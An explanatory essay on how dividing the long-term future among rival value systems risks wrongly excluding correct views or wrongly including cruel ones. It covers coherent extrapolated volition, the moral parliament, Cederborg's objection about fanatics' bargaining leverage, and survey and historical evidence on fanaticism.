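# Wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion of value systems under moral uncertainty

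## What does it mean to exclude or include a value system wrongly?

Wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion are two mistakes people could make when dividing the resources of the long-term future among rival value systems. A value system is a set of final aims that a person, group or artificial agent would use resources to pursue, such as the happiness of every creature that can feel or the glory of one particular god. Its share is the resources and decision power it receives. Wrongful exclusion means permanently denying a share to a value system that well-informed and unhurried reflection would show to be correct, or to be a needed part of the correct view. Wrongful inclusion means giving a share to a value system whose adherents use it to create vast suffering.

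The word "wrongful" describes the outcome and does not imply blame. A committee could carefully weigh everything known at the time and still wrongfully exclude a view.

The problem comes from the literature on what might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at almost all intellectual work. If AGI speeds up technology enough, people now alive may have to decide who controls other stars and galaxies, and for what purpose.

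### Why anyone would divide the future

Almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, according to *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Reaching them may take little energy. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that sending small, very fast probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to the galaxies beyond, would take minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

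If everyone agreed on what resources were for, nobody would need to divide them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that people will reach such agreement, even with superintelligent advisers. People today widely agree that health and wealth are valuable, but those goods serve almost any aim. Once technology lets each group pursue its own final aims to the limit, the groups will want different things. The essay compares reflection to a walk. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles a small difference in heading has put them far apart. These arguments are theoretical, since nobody has watched a society reflect for a thousand years with machine help, but they make it sensible to plan for lasting disagreement.

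Groups that disagree might fight for all the available resources or agree to split them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a case in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, while a deal would give each side 5,000. If each side values resources by their logarithm, so that every tenfold increase is worth the same to it, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, one-fiftieth of what the deal offers. The essay acknowledges that the deal's weak point is enforcement, since a side that becomes confident of winning has a strong reason to break it.

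A division also allows moral trade, which Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian, and both think the world is better as a result. Forethought applies the idea on a larger scale. Suppose that most people want a happy, free and recognisably human society, and that a minority of total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

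Some groups have little to offer one another, such as two that each want as much of the universe as possible for different and very specific uses. Trust is also difficult. Superintelligent AI might make contracts that no party can break, which would ensure that Paul keeps to his diet. But Victoria also needs to know that he would not have given up meat anyway, and Ord thinks contract law cannot help with that. Groups that can bargain can also threaten one another, which is a drawback of any division among many holders.

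Moral trade matters for exclusion mainly because it can make a small share worth far more than its size suggests. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a society of a million people, each deciding what to do with a distant galaxy. Everyone could end up better off if they all switched from selfish projects to things that they all value to some degree. Someone without a galaxy has nothing to contribute to such an arrangement, so a value system may lose much more when its share goes from small to none than when it goes from large to small.

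### Why a division might last

Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change values, institutions or holdings any longer. Forethought points out that, if "can" is read strictly, this definition doesn't cover cases where rulers could change course but never will. The outcome for a value system without a share is almost the same in both cases.

AGI could bring about lock-in through law. A dominant power would train an AGI to enforce a certain constitution, then give it control of robotic police and armed forces. It would store copies in many places so that no single accident could destroy the system, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goal. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify what the other's machines would obey. Death has so far limited how long anyone's values could govern, but digital people would not age.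 People who design their successors could also pass on their values exactly.

Distance could also let groups keep whatever they got at the start, even without a constitution. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests that a group holding a star system could defend it against a far richer attacker, because the attacker would have to cross light-years and the defender could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy what the attacker came for. The initial allocation would favour whoever is strongest when settlement begins if star systems are first come, first served, or whoever is richest if they are auctioned.

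Defenders have held the advantage before, behind castle walls and in trenches, but new weapons ended it each time. The argument that a division of holdings would last therefore assumes that no new weapons remain to be invented. Forethought does not claim to be confident that the mechanisms will arrive, and its view that lasting effects from events in our lifetimes are "reasonably likely" is only a considered judgement. But the two errors matter even if the division is not certain to last, because if holdings do freeze, a mistake in the first allocation will persist as long as civilisation does, unless somebody has arranged a way to reverse it.

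### The possible outcomes

Here, a value system counts as harmful if a share given to it would be used to create vast suffering. The first two rows of the table give the four basic outcomes, and the third covers value systems that are neither vindicated nor harmful.

| If the value system is... | ...and gets no share | ...and gets a share |
|---|---|---|
| Vindicated | **Wrongful exclusion.** The future permanently lacks something that matters. | Correct inclusion. Its holders can pursue what matters, or trade for it. |
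| Harmful | Correct exclusion. The suffering does not occur. | **Wrongful inclusion.** The share pays for vast suffering. |
| Mistaken but harmless | Other value systems can use the resources. Its holders go without. | It uses up resources, and nobody suffers. |

Mistaken but harmless projects may well be common. Forethought imagines people who collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or who want more and more shrines to their own image. Including such people means losing whatever better use the same galaxies could have had. That loss may be large, but it is limited, because a galaxy full of shrines is at worst worth nothing, while a galaxy full of suffering is worth less than nothing. If some groups do good and the others merely waste their resources, the value of the future as a whole falls somewhere between worthless and excellent. Forethought observes that the total can drop below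 zero once some groups produce bad things.

Two invented cases help distinguish the errors. In the first, a small group believes that a certain kind of digital mind can suffer, and everyone else treats these minds as appliances. The minds do not object, because their designers built them never to complain. Forethought stresses how much past moral progress depended on mistreated people who protested and went on strike. Chickens, which humans slaughter at a rate of some 200 million a day, cannot do that, and neither could these minds. The small group might achieve a lot for them with a modest share, since the majority may lose almost nothing by treating the minds better and would ask for little in return. If the group is right and receives no share, nobody will bargain for the minds.

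In the second case, a group wants eternal punishment for people it considers wicked. If it were given a few star systems, it would fill them with digital prisoners whose pain never stopped. Giving the group those star systems would be a wrongful inclusion on a very large scale.

Actual value systems may combine views that should be included with views that should be excluded. A sect that wants eternal punishment might also be the only one to take digital minds into account. Giving the sect its full share would then wrongly include its support for eternal punishment, while giving it no share would wrongly exclude its concern for digital minds.

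### Shares, votes and protection

Denying the punishment view a share is different from silencing or harming its believers, because shares go to value systems, while votes and legal protection belong to people. A believer who gets no star system for his prison can still have a house and an income, vote on common rules, preach, and call the police when someone attacks him.

Rulers have often attacked a view by withdrawing protection from the people who hold it. Forethought describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass and executed scores of Catholics. An argument that the punishment view should receive no share does not support treating its holders in this way.

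A vote does not guarantee a share. As Forethought warns, a majority can ban activities that it cares little about but that a minority values highly. This can happen even when the minority votes on every decision, so the supporters of the digital minds could lose everything in a fair election.

A person is hardest to separate from their values when those values cannot change. Forethought imagines a religious zealot who edits his mind so that no evidence could shake his faith. If his values lose their share, he loses nearly everything he wants, and the same goes for an artificial agent built around a single aim. It would be glib to tell him that the decision concerned only his values, even if he is still alive, safe and entitled to vote.

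### Two reasons for giving a share

One reason to give a value system a share is that it may be right. Another is that people hold it, and fairness or peace requires giving them something. The two reasons often support the same policy, and people switch from one to the other without noticing.

The first reason rests on moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral view is correct. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) distinguishes it from uncertainty about facts. One can know exactly how a digital mind works and still be unsure whether its pain counts as much as a human's. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, such as the 0.5 one has that a fair coin will land heads. If views get shares because they may be right, the case for giving a view a share should grow stronger with the credence the view deserves, and the number of people who hold it should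 not directly matter.

Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can use the same framework but has to define "vindicated" differently. Forethought argues that, on such a view, different people may well reach different conclusions on reflection. "Vindicated" then has to mean supported by the kind of reflection that the people making the division would endorse, and the credence is a forecast of where that reflection would lead.

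Under the second reason, a value system's weight depends on how many people hold it if the concern is fairness, and on how much power they have if the concern is peace. In the two invented cases, suppose that a few hundred people side with the digital minds, while a billion people, with an army, believe in eternal punishment. Weighting by credence might give the few hundred a real share and the billion almost nothing, whereas weighting by numbers or military power would reverse the order.

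The case of the two great powers shows this slide clearly. Forethought favours an early deal partly because both sides would prefer it to the gamble, and partly because anyone who is morally uncertain should prefer a diverse future to a bet on one value system. Both reasons have force, but the even split in the example comes from even odds of winning, which are not evidence of whose values are correct. A third view with no state behind it gets nothing from the deal, however plausible it is. Ord faces the same choice when he asks how one might average the gains from moral trade across different views, and he leaves open whether to weight the views by "probability or popularity".

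The popularity of a moral view could be evidence for it. Ord thinks people's moral views probably at least cluster near the correct one, if there is one, in which case a billion believers should raise one's credence in a view somewhat. But people also adopt views because of pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after heavy pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Forethought cites this among several cases in which power changed moral opinion. When force or convenience explains why so many people hold a view, its popularity is little evidence that it is true.

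A value system is wrongly excluded, in the sense used here, only if reflection would have vindicated it. A government that gives no share to a popular but mistaken creed may act unfairly, and may start a war, but it does not wrongly exclude that creed. The more troubling case is a correct moral view that nobody currently holds, which Ord allows is possible. Dividing shares by number of supporters or by power would give that view nothing, even though no one decided to exclude it.

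## What happens if everyone's values are included?

Basing decisions on what everyone would want after long reflection is one way to make room for a correct moral view that nobody holds yet. It might also seem to make wrongful exclusion impossible, since no committee would have to judge which value systems deserve a share. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) suggested as the goal for a superintelligent AI. Critics have since found ways in which CEV could give control of the future to people who want others to suffer, and the main proposed fixes all exclude something again.

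### What the AI would compute

Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his words but wouldn't get him the diamond he wants. The AI would make this kind of correction on a far larger scale. It would predict what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had grown up further together with everyone else. It would then act where those predicted wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives a simple example. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that prevented, but it should leave pizza toppings alone, because people would still disagree about them.

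Extrapolation could remove some cruel wishes without anyone having to exclude them. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. A later Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI doesn't count it as part of what Fred wants. This works because Fred's own values condemn the wish. Extrapolation wouldn't remove the wish of someone who still believed after reflection that Steve ought to suffer.

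When measuring agreement, Yudkowsky would let a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%. He also wanted it to be easier to block an outcome than to bring one about. Under those rules, a few people who wanted hell for everyone else would fail, because everyone else would strongly object. But in the same essay, he decided he no longer wanted to commit to building in rules for compromise, because they are hard to remove if people must first compromise on removing them. He meant CEV only as a starting point, which could replace itself with whatever procedure humanity turned out to prefer.

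### Why start with everyone alive?

Yudkowsky's main reason for including everyone is that the programmers have no special right to decide. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are about to build a superintelligence and are sincerely afraid of ruining the future. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew in the same position. They would like to tell him to follow the Qur'an, but he would never agree. The best advice he might accept is to distrust his present self, extrapolate, and include the whole world. Yudkowsky thinks he should follow the same advice himself. The argument has much more force for people who already suspect that they may be badly wrong than for someone who is sure of his values and able to impose them.

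The obvious alternative is to start with a selected group, such as Nobel laureates. Samantha Atkins, one of Yudkowsky's early readers, asked whether a few rare people might have a better vision than humanity as a whole, perhaps the one most people would reach once they were wise enough. An AI could study a few hundred minds more easily than billions, and careful selection might keep out the torturers.

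Yudkowsky replied that if most people would reach the better vision when wiser, then extrapolating everyone should find it. If the programmers instead write their own definition of wisdom or kindness into the AI, they are taking over the world by proxy. The chosen few might also need extrapolating to be good enough, in which case the AI might as well extrapolate everyone. The laureates are a poor choice in any case, because a physics prize is evidence of intelligence, which extrapolation would supply, but little evidence of kindness. A small group is also more likely to share a blind spot. These answers are weakest in the case that matters most, where most people would never reach the better vision. A well-chosen group could then produce a better future, and Yudkowsky's only remaining objection is that nobody has the right to choose the group.

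Starting with everyone alive also leaves out animals, the dead, and minds that do not exist yet. Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals:

- If animals matter, extrapolated humans will realise it and protect them.
- Extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as to rule as gods over other animals that suffer.
- People who care about animals can fairly be asked to spend some of their own influence on them, since others may not care.

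Arbital admits that the first two reasons would equally justify including only the people who contributed to the project. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third reason, which is political and does not cover animals, because they do not fund the project and cannot withdraw their support. Young children and uncontacted tribes are powerless too, but Arbital includes them, partly because they will live in the future the AI shapes and partly because their relatives might object.

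The boundary therefore depends more on fairness and peace among people than on the chance that a view is correct. The digital minds from the earlier example would have no say and would depend on enough humans coming to care about them.

Arbital also defends the boundary as a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. A commenter on the article doubts this. The rich might want weight to match present influence, traditionalists might want to count everyone who ever lived, and parents of large families might want to count future generations. Equal weights would also sharply reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs, so including everyone equally might not prevent a fight.

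### The "selfish bastards" problem

Including everyone's values could lead to wrongful inclusion by majority if most people, even after reflection, would not care about others. Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that only 20% of humanity might turn out to be nice. The other 80% would not vote for their own torment, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent minds, who would have no vote. He called this "a real possibility". Arbital calls it the "selfish bastards" problem and describes a harder version, in which 90% of people would enjoy being God-Emperors so much that their gain would outweigh even the strong objections of the other 10%.

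Yudkowsky rejected a bill of rights as a solution because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He did accept an off switch, a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and approve or stop it, but not edit it. The programmers might get three tries at most, because anyone who looked through sixteen outcomes for one they liked would in effect be choosing the future themselves. The judge could also stop a good future out of shock. Yudkowsky pointed out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

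Arbital's remedy relies on people's extrapolated judgement, which should be less prone to this kind of shock. It has four steps:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone. If a predicted person worries about the check in the next step, the AI deletes that worry, so that the check cannot distort the result.
2. The AI extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and lets them vote yes or no on the result. They cannot amend it. The AI also removes any thought that the fallback might suit them better, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.
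3. If the contributors vote yes, the AI carries out the result. If they vote no, it extrapolates everyone again, but drops every decision process that, given unchecked power, would neither work out what other people want nor care about their welfare.
4. The contributors vote on this fallback in the same way. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

Arbital defends the third step by arguing that the people it drops cannot consistently complain, because if it is acceptable for them to act without regard for others, it is acceptable for others to drop them. Arbital also considers this the smallest filter that would deal with the problem.

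The first vote protects only the victims whom the contributors would care about after reflection. If only a few hundred people would come to care about the digital minds, and none of them had contributed to the project, the contributors might approve a future full of suffering minds.

The fallback could also exclude the wrong people. It keeps those who care about what others want or how they fare, so the AI would drop a value system that puts all value in something else, such as beauty or the glory of a god, even if reflection would have vindicated it. But the fallback might keep a man who sincerely believes that centuries of pain purify the soul, because he does care about other people's welfare as he understands it.

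### The moral parliament

People may still disagree after reflection, so CEV needs a way to settle what the AI does. Arbital points to the parliamentary model, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed and Newberry and Ord (2021) worked out in detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. The model was designed for one person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely they think it is to be correct. The delegates bargain and then vote.

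The delegates believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. This false belief is deliberate, because if the delegates expected ordinary majority voting, a group with 51% of the votes could ignore everyone else. Since they expect a lottery, they think even a small minority might win, so the others have a reason to offer it something.

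In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory that counts only human welfare and so favours the pie, which she would enjoy most. She gives 30% to a theory that counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to one that bans pork. Only the ten delegates in a hundred who represent the all-animals theory clearly favour the curry, but no delegate strongly objects to it, and Newberry and Ord think it would probably win.

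In CEV the delegates represent people instead of theories. According to Arbital, this should protect animals, because a few people would care about them intensely and most others would lose little by giving way.

Newberry and Ord also argue that their parliament resists fanaticism. If someone weighs theories by the stakes they assign, a theory that treats an insect's death as seriously as a human's could dominate every decision, however implausible the theory is. In the parliament, extreme stakes don't give a theory extra delegates.

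But a delegate's power also depends on what the others expect to happen if they fail to agree. Here they expect the lottery, known as the random-dictator baseline, in which each group has a chance of imposing its first choice on everyone. This gives the other delegates a reason to offer a group concessions in return for not doing what it wants.

### What 1% could demand

Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) shows how badly including everyone's values might harm people. He imagines a small number of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves to suffer as much as possible, and who still believe this after reflection.

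Suppose that everyone else values heaven at +1, nothing at 0 and hell at −100. If 1% of people want hell for the others, and the remaining 99% want heaven for all, then the lottery is worth this much to the 99%:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

In a note he added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky gives a version of Cederborg's objection in which the 99% would let the fanatics have every galaxy, and keep nothing themselves, as long as the fanatics agreed not to hurt them. He accepts the objection and says it is more than enough reason not to start bargaining from a random dictator.

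The deal in Cederborg's own version is worse. His fanatics want punishment more than galaxies, and would trade a small chance of the greatest punishment for the certainty of a lesser one. The worse the greatest punishment the AI could invent, the worse the lesser one can be. Suppose the AI could devise a punishment worth −10,000, a hundred times as bad as the hell in the example. The lottery would then be worth 0.99 − 100 = −99.01 to the heretics, so their delegates would do better to accept a certain outcome of −99, which is almost as bad as the original hell.

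The lottery never takes place. If the delegates made no deal and voted for their first choices, heaven would win with 99% of the votes. By making a deal, the majority would give up everything to avoid a danger that the delegates only imagine. Cederborg points out that if the delegates were told the truth, any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else, which would bring back the problem of the selfish majority.

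The designers could instead decide that nothing would happen if the delegates failed to agree. The fanatics could then no longer use the chance of hell as leverage. But if every delegate had to consent, a fanatic who thought a world of unpunished heretics was worse than nothing would block any deal that spared the heretics.

Two possible replies to Cederborg are that such fanatics are very rare and that suffering need not outweigh happiness. Both can be tested by changing the numbers. If a fraction *p* of people want hell for the rest, and hell is worth −*h*, the baseline lottery is worth 1 − *p*(1 + *h*) to the rest. If value rises in proportion to resources, they would give up at most a fraction *p*(1 + *h*) of all resources before they preferred the lottery.

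| People who want hell for others | Value of hell | Baseline for the rest | Most the rest would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −100 | −0.01 | Everything |
| 0.1% | −100 | 0.899 | 10.1% |
| 1% | −1 | 0.98 | 2% |

If only 0.1% of people are fanatics, they can no longer take everything, but they could still get up to 10.1% of all resources, about a hundred times their share of the population. They could get more if hell were worse. If hell were worth −1,000, the baseline for the rest would be 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, and 0.1% could again demand everything. Surveys can count the people who believe in hell today, but not those who would still want it for others after reflection, who may be very few. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that even a dictator would probably not need anyone to suffer once he no longer had to struggle to keep power.

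The second reply makes more difference in this example. If hell is only as bad as heaven is good, the fanatics can get at most 2%, or twice their share. But the baseline depends on how people rate the two outcomes, and they may rate hell as worse even if its pain is only as intense as heaven's joy. Someone might defend equal ratings by arguing that evolution made agony stronger than joy in animals, and that engineers could build minds in which the two were equal. If a person believed the engineers and would still refuse a coin toss between heaven and hell, he rates hell as worse than −1, and his delegate would bargain on that basis.

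With both changes, the baseline is 0.998 and the fanatics can get at most 0.2%. This would be a small loss, but the parliament would still reward hostility, since groups can get more the worse they would treat other people. Suppose 1% of people are harmless but selfish, and would leave everyone else with nothing if they ruled. The baseline would be 0.99, and the others would give up at most 1%. If the 1% were kinder, and their rule would be worth 0.9 to everyone else, the baseline would be 0.999, and the others would give up at most 0.1%.

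### Letting people veto hostile wishes about themselves

Cederborg proposes changing which wishes count. The AI would consider a wish about Steve only if the wish expresses concern for his wellbeing, or if Steve approves of the AI considering it. The same rule would protect everyone else in the group, so the fanatics could no longer use their votes to seek hell for the heretics. If the worst they could do with total power was to leave the others with nothing, the baseline would rise to 0.99, and they could ask for at most 1%.

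The rule removes particular wishes and leaves a person's other aims in place. This suits the sect that wants eternal punishment for the wicked but is also the only group that cares about digital minds. The AI would ignore the sect's wish for punishment and still count its wishes for digital minds. Arbital's fallback might drop the sect's whole way of deciding, including its concern for digital minds.

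But some wishes that go against a person may be justified. Most people want murderers to go to prison, and not mainly for the murderers' own good. If Steve is a murderer and objects to prison, the rule might discard the wish to send him there. The AI could still count concern for his future victims, but it would ignore the belief that he deserves punishment. If the correct moral view includes some retribution, that part of it would have no influence, which is a form of wrongful exclusion. The same could happen to the belief that Steve owns too much and should share his wealth.

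Many wishes also concern more than one person. Suppose Steve runs a prison full of suffering people, and his neighbours want to close it. They are concerned for the prisoners, but their wish goes against Steve. Cederborg's short statement of the rule does not settle whether Steve could veto this wish, though Cederborg offers the rule as a starting point for a range of designs.

The rule may also let in too much. Concern for Steve's wellbeing counts whether or not he approves, so the rule might admit a zealot who wanted to convert him by force to save his soul, or the man who thinks pain purifies. Cederborg thinks that almost any common-sense reading of the rule would block the punishments in his example. That seems right for fanatics who say openly that they want to hurt people, but less clear for people who sincerely believe they are helping.

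The rule gives no protection to minds outside the group. A sadist who wants to create new minds and torture them has no hostile wish about anyone alive, so nobody has a veto. Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment involves 10^15 new minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic will care about them as much as possible. The rule might block this because the aim is to hurt the heretic, but it would not block the same torture if the sadist enjoyed it for its own sake. A direct ban on creating suffering minds would cover both cases.

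Cederborg concludes more broadly that Steve should oppose any AI designed to do what a group wants, because billions of other people would decide which wishes about him it adopted and he would have no real influence. The thought experiment does not quite establish this, because it shows only that one way of bargaining can give a few hostile people enormous power. How dangerous other designs would be for Steve depends on how many people wish him harm and on how much the rules let them gain from wishing it.

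### Threats by people who don't want anyone to suffer

Cederborg's fanatics want suffering for its own sake, but other people might create it only to get something else. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice commits to mistreating a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he complies, Alice spends the resources on things he considers worthless. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

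Even a few threats could do great damage if people carry them out. Suppose hell is again 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and the rest on heaven. The total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the threats outweigh everything good. Forethought finds that many moral views are exposed to losses like this, especially those that give extra weight to suffering. Views that put a ceiling on how good the future can be are also at risk if they count good and bad things separately, since the good soon reaches its ceiling while the bad keeps adding up.

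Even threats that nobody carries out could do a lot of harm. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. A law against threats might help, but Forethought doubts that every group would agree to one, or that it would last. Forethought says it has not studied the subject deeply, and that little public research exists, partly because writing about threats can make them more likely.

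Bob can discourage Alice by making it known that he never gives in to threats. She then gains nothing from hurting animals, though she may still do it once to show that she is serious. The same policy would not deter a sincere fanatic, who would use his share to hurt people whatever anyone offered him. The only ways to stop him are to deny him the means or to forbid the act.

Excluding cruel value systems would not stop Alice either, because her aims may be harmless. She might want the resources for a collection of Roman coins, in which case she would pass any test that looked only at her ultimate aims. Reflection might not change her behaviour, since a wiser Alice could still see that threats work. And if Bob refused to give in to threats but was willing to compromise with people who sincerely wanted animals to suffer, Alice would have a reason to edit her own mind so that she sincerely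 wanted it too.

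## How likely is each error?

How much we should fear sincere fanatics, or people like Alice who might turn themselves into fanatics, depends on how common cruel aims are and how well they hold up under reflection. For any value system, two credences matter, the credence that it is harmful and the credence that reflection would vindicate it. They need not add up to 1, because most value systems are probably neither harmful nor vindicated, and the sect that wants eternal punishment but also cares about digital minds might be partly both.

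The likelihood of either error cannot be measured directly. The evidence on harm consists of a survey, a count of historical atrocities, and a dispute about how reflection affects cruel people. There is less evidence on vindication, and it comes mostly from the history of moral mistakes.

### How many people want a hell?

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an essay about what dogmatic and violent ideologies could do with very powerful AI, includes a survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The researchers analysed only the 1,084 whose answers passed their quality checks. They called a respondent "consistent and concerning" if he or she met three conditions:

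1. The respondent agreed, with at least 5 on a seven-point scale, that if hell didn't exist "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".
2. Asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, the respondent chose "Forever" over all the shorter options, which ran from "Not at all" to "Millions of years".
3. The respondent moved a slider to show that at least 1% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever.

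Between 11% and 14% met all three conditions in the US, the UK and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The researchers tried two other statements in place of the first condition and got similar results.

| Statement the respondent agreed with | US, UK, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
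| We should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The last row is the most relevant here because it covers what respondents would do if they had the power. More than half of the 1,084 respondents thought that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserve unbearable pain forever, and a quarter thought that at least 7% do.

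These numbers are startling, and some people may not have been paying attention. The researchers dropped anyone who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, or gave an impossible age. An earlier question had asked what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives. To check for consistency, the researchers also dropped anyone whose answers to that question and the slider question added up to more than 110%. In a stricter analysis, they also required fluency in the survey's language, a total of no more than 100%, and written answers that showed some thought. The results for the 748 people who remained were similar, though slightly less punitive.

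Random clicking cannot explain much of the result either. The duration question had eleven options, so someone who clicked at random would meet the first two conditions with probability 3/7 × 1/11, or about 4%. Almost any slider position would satisfy the third. Someone who always chose the most extreme answer would meet all three, but most such people should fail the consistency test, because they would put both proportions at 100%.

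The three conditions made a large difference in Pakistan, where 51% agreed with creating hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Some of those who agreed with creating hell but didn't meet the other conditions may have wanted it as a deterrent, and others were probably inconsistent. Only 13% of the Pakistani respondents had passed the quality checks, so the researchers consider this their least reliable sample.

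The samples also don't represent whole populations. The researchers recruited Americans and Britons through Prolific, a paid survey website, and everyone else through another service, Positly. About 39% of the Americans on Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in an American sample from Positly, which is much closer to the national figure. The comparison between countries therefore mixes national differences with differences between the websites. With an average of about 180 usable respondents per country, a result of 12% has a margin of error of around five percentage points from sampling alone.

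### From an answer to an act

Even a careful and honest answer is weak evidence of what someone would do with a galaxy, because agreeing with a statement commits them to nothing. The researchers suspect that many respondents read the hell question quickly, took it to be about whether they opposed evil people, and answered that they strongly did. Among religious respondents, there may be a further gap between answer and action, because Christianity and Islam reserve hell for God. According to the essay, no serious theologian is known to have proposed building one, and most believers would probably consider the idea blasphemous if someone offered them the chance.

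The answers probably reflect real attitudes at least partly, because people who wanted hell created also scored somewhat higher on a sadism scale (a correlation of 0.25) and on several questions about fanatical attitudes (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are modest, and could partly reflect a tendency to agree with any survey statement.

Survey answers that take little effort to give may also deserve more weight than usual. In the past, people who wanted to hurt others on a large scale had to organise it, pay for it, and often watch. The essay points out that the crew who bombed Hiroshima probably couldn't have killed its inhabitants by hand. A powerful AI might ask its owner what he wants and then do it. Acting on a wish would then take little more effort than answering a survey, but the owner of a share would still have to want the punishment more than the other things he could have with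 the same resources.

The essay also estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people today, or 6–12% of the world, are fanatics, defined as people who combine absolute certainty, hatred of an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. This estimate comes mainly from adding up survey answers in support of religious or political violence, and according to the essay, it depends heavily on where one sets the threshold. It doesn't measure how many people would build a hell, since someone can approve of killing apostates without wanting anybody to suffer forever.

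### The worst atrocities since 1800

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also examines behaviour, which is usually better evidence than surveys. It finds that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the mass killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The exceptions are King Leopold's Congo, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, where it was rivalry between great powers. The ten atrocities account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths in all 116 events that killed more than 100,000 people.

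The researchers, who say plainly that they are not historians, had to make many judgement calls:

- They counted only intentional killing. They included the Ukrainian famine under Stalin because they think he made it worse on purpose, but left out the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million, and famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million.
- For the Taiping Rebellion, the Congo and the Dungan Revolt (another Chinese uprising), they counted deaths from disease and starvation too, because the records are too poor to separate them. They think direct violence caused only about half the deaths in the two Chinese cases.
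- They split the Second World War into three entries.
- They left out the Atlantic and the Arab slave trades, each of which killed over 15 million people, because most of those deaths came before 1800.
- They did not adjust for world population. If they had, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have entered the list, leaving seven fanatical cases out of ten.

The general finding holds under most of these choices. The Second World War, Mao's China, Stalin's Soviet Union and the Taiping Rebellion together killed more than 100 million people, however one groups them. But "major driver" means only that fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes. A commenter on the essay argues that ideology often accompanies wars of conquest that would have happened anyway, and cites the Mongols, who killed on a huge scale without thinking their enemies evil. One of the researchers replies that a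 pure conqueror would have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever. That reply seems right for eternal punishment, though a conqueror with a share could still do plenty of harm.

The larger problem is that these figures measure how often fanaticism was present when an atrocity occurred, while a committee dividing the future would need to know how often fanatical groups commit atrocities when they get the chance. That rate could be much lower. Hundreds of millions of people hold views that the essay classes as fanatical, and nearly all of them never kill anyone, though most also never have the power to commit an atrocity. Estimating the rate would require counting the fanatical movements that gained power and did not go on to mass murder, which the essay doesn't attempt.

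The essay identifies three authoritarian states that fanatical ideologies clearly govern today: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. They have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. If the future were divided by number of supporters instead of present wealth, the people the essay counts as fanatics would together receive 6–12% of it. According to the essay, even 1% of the reachable universe would be enough for suffering on an astronomical scale.

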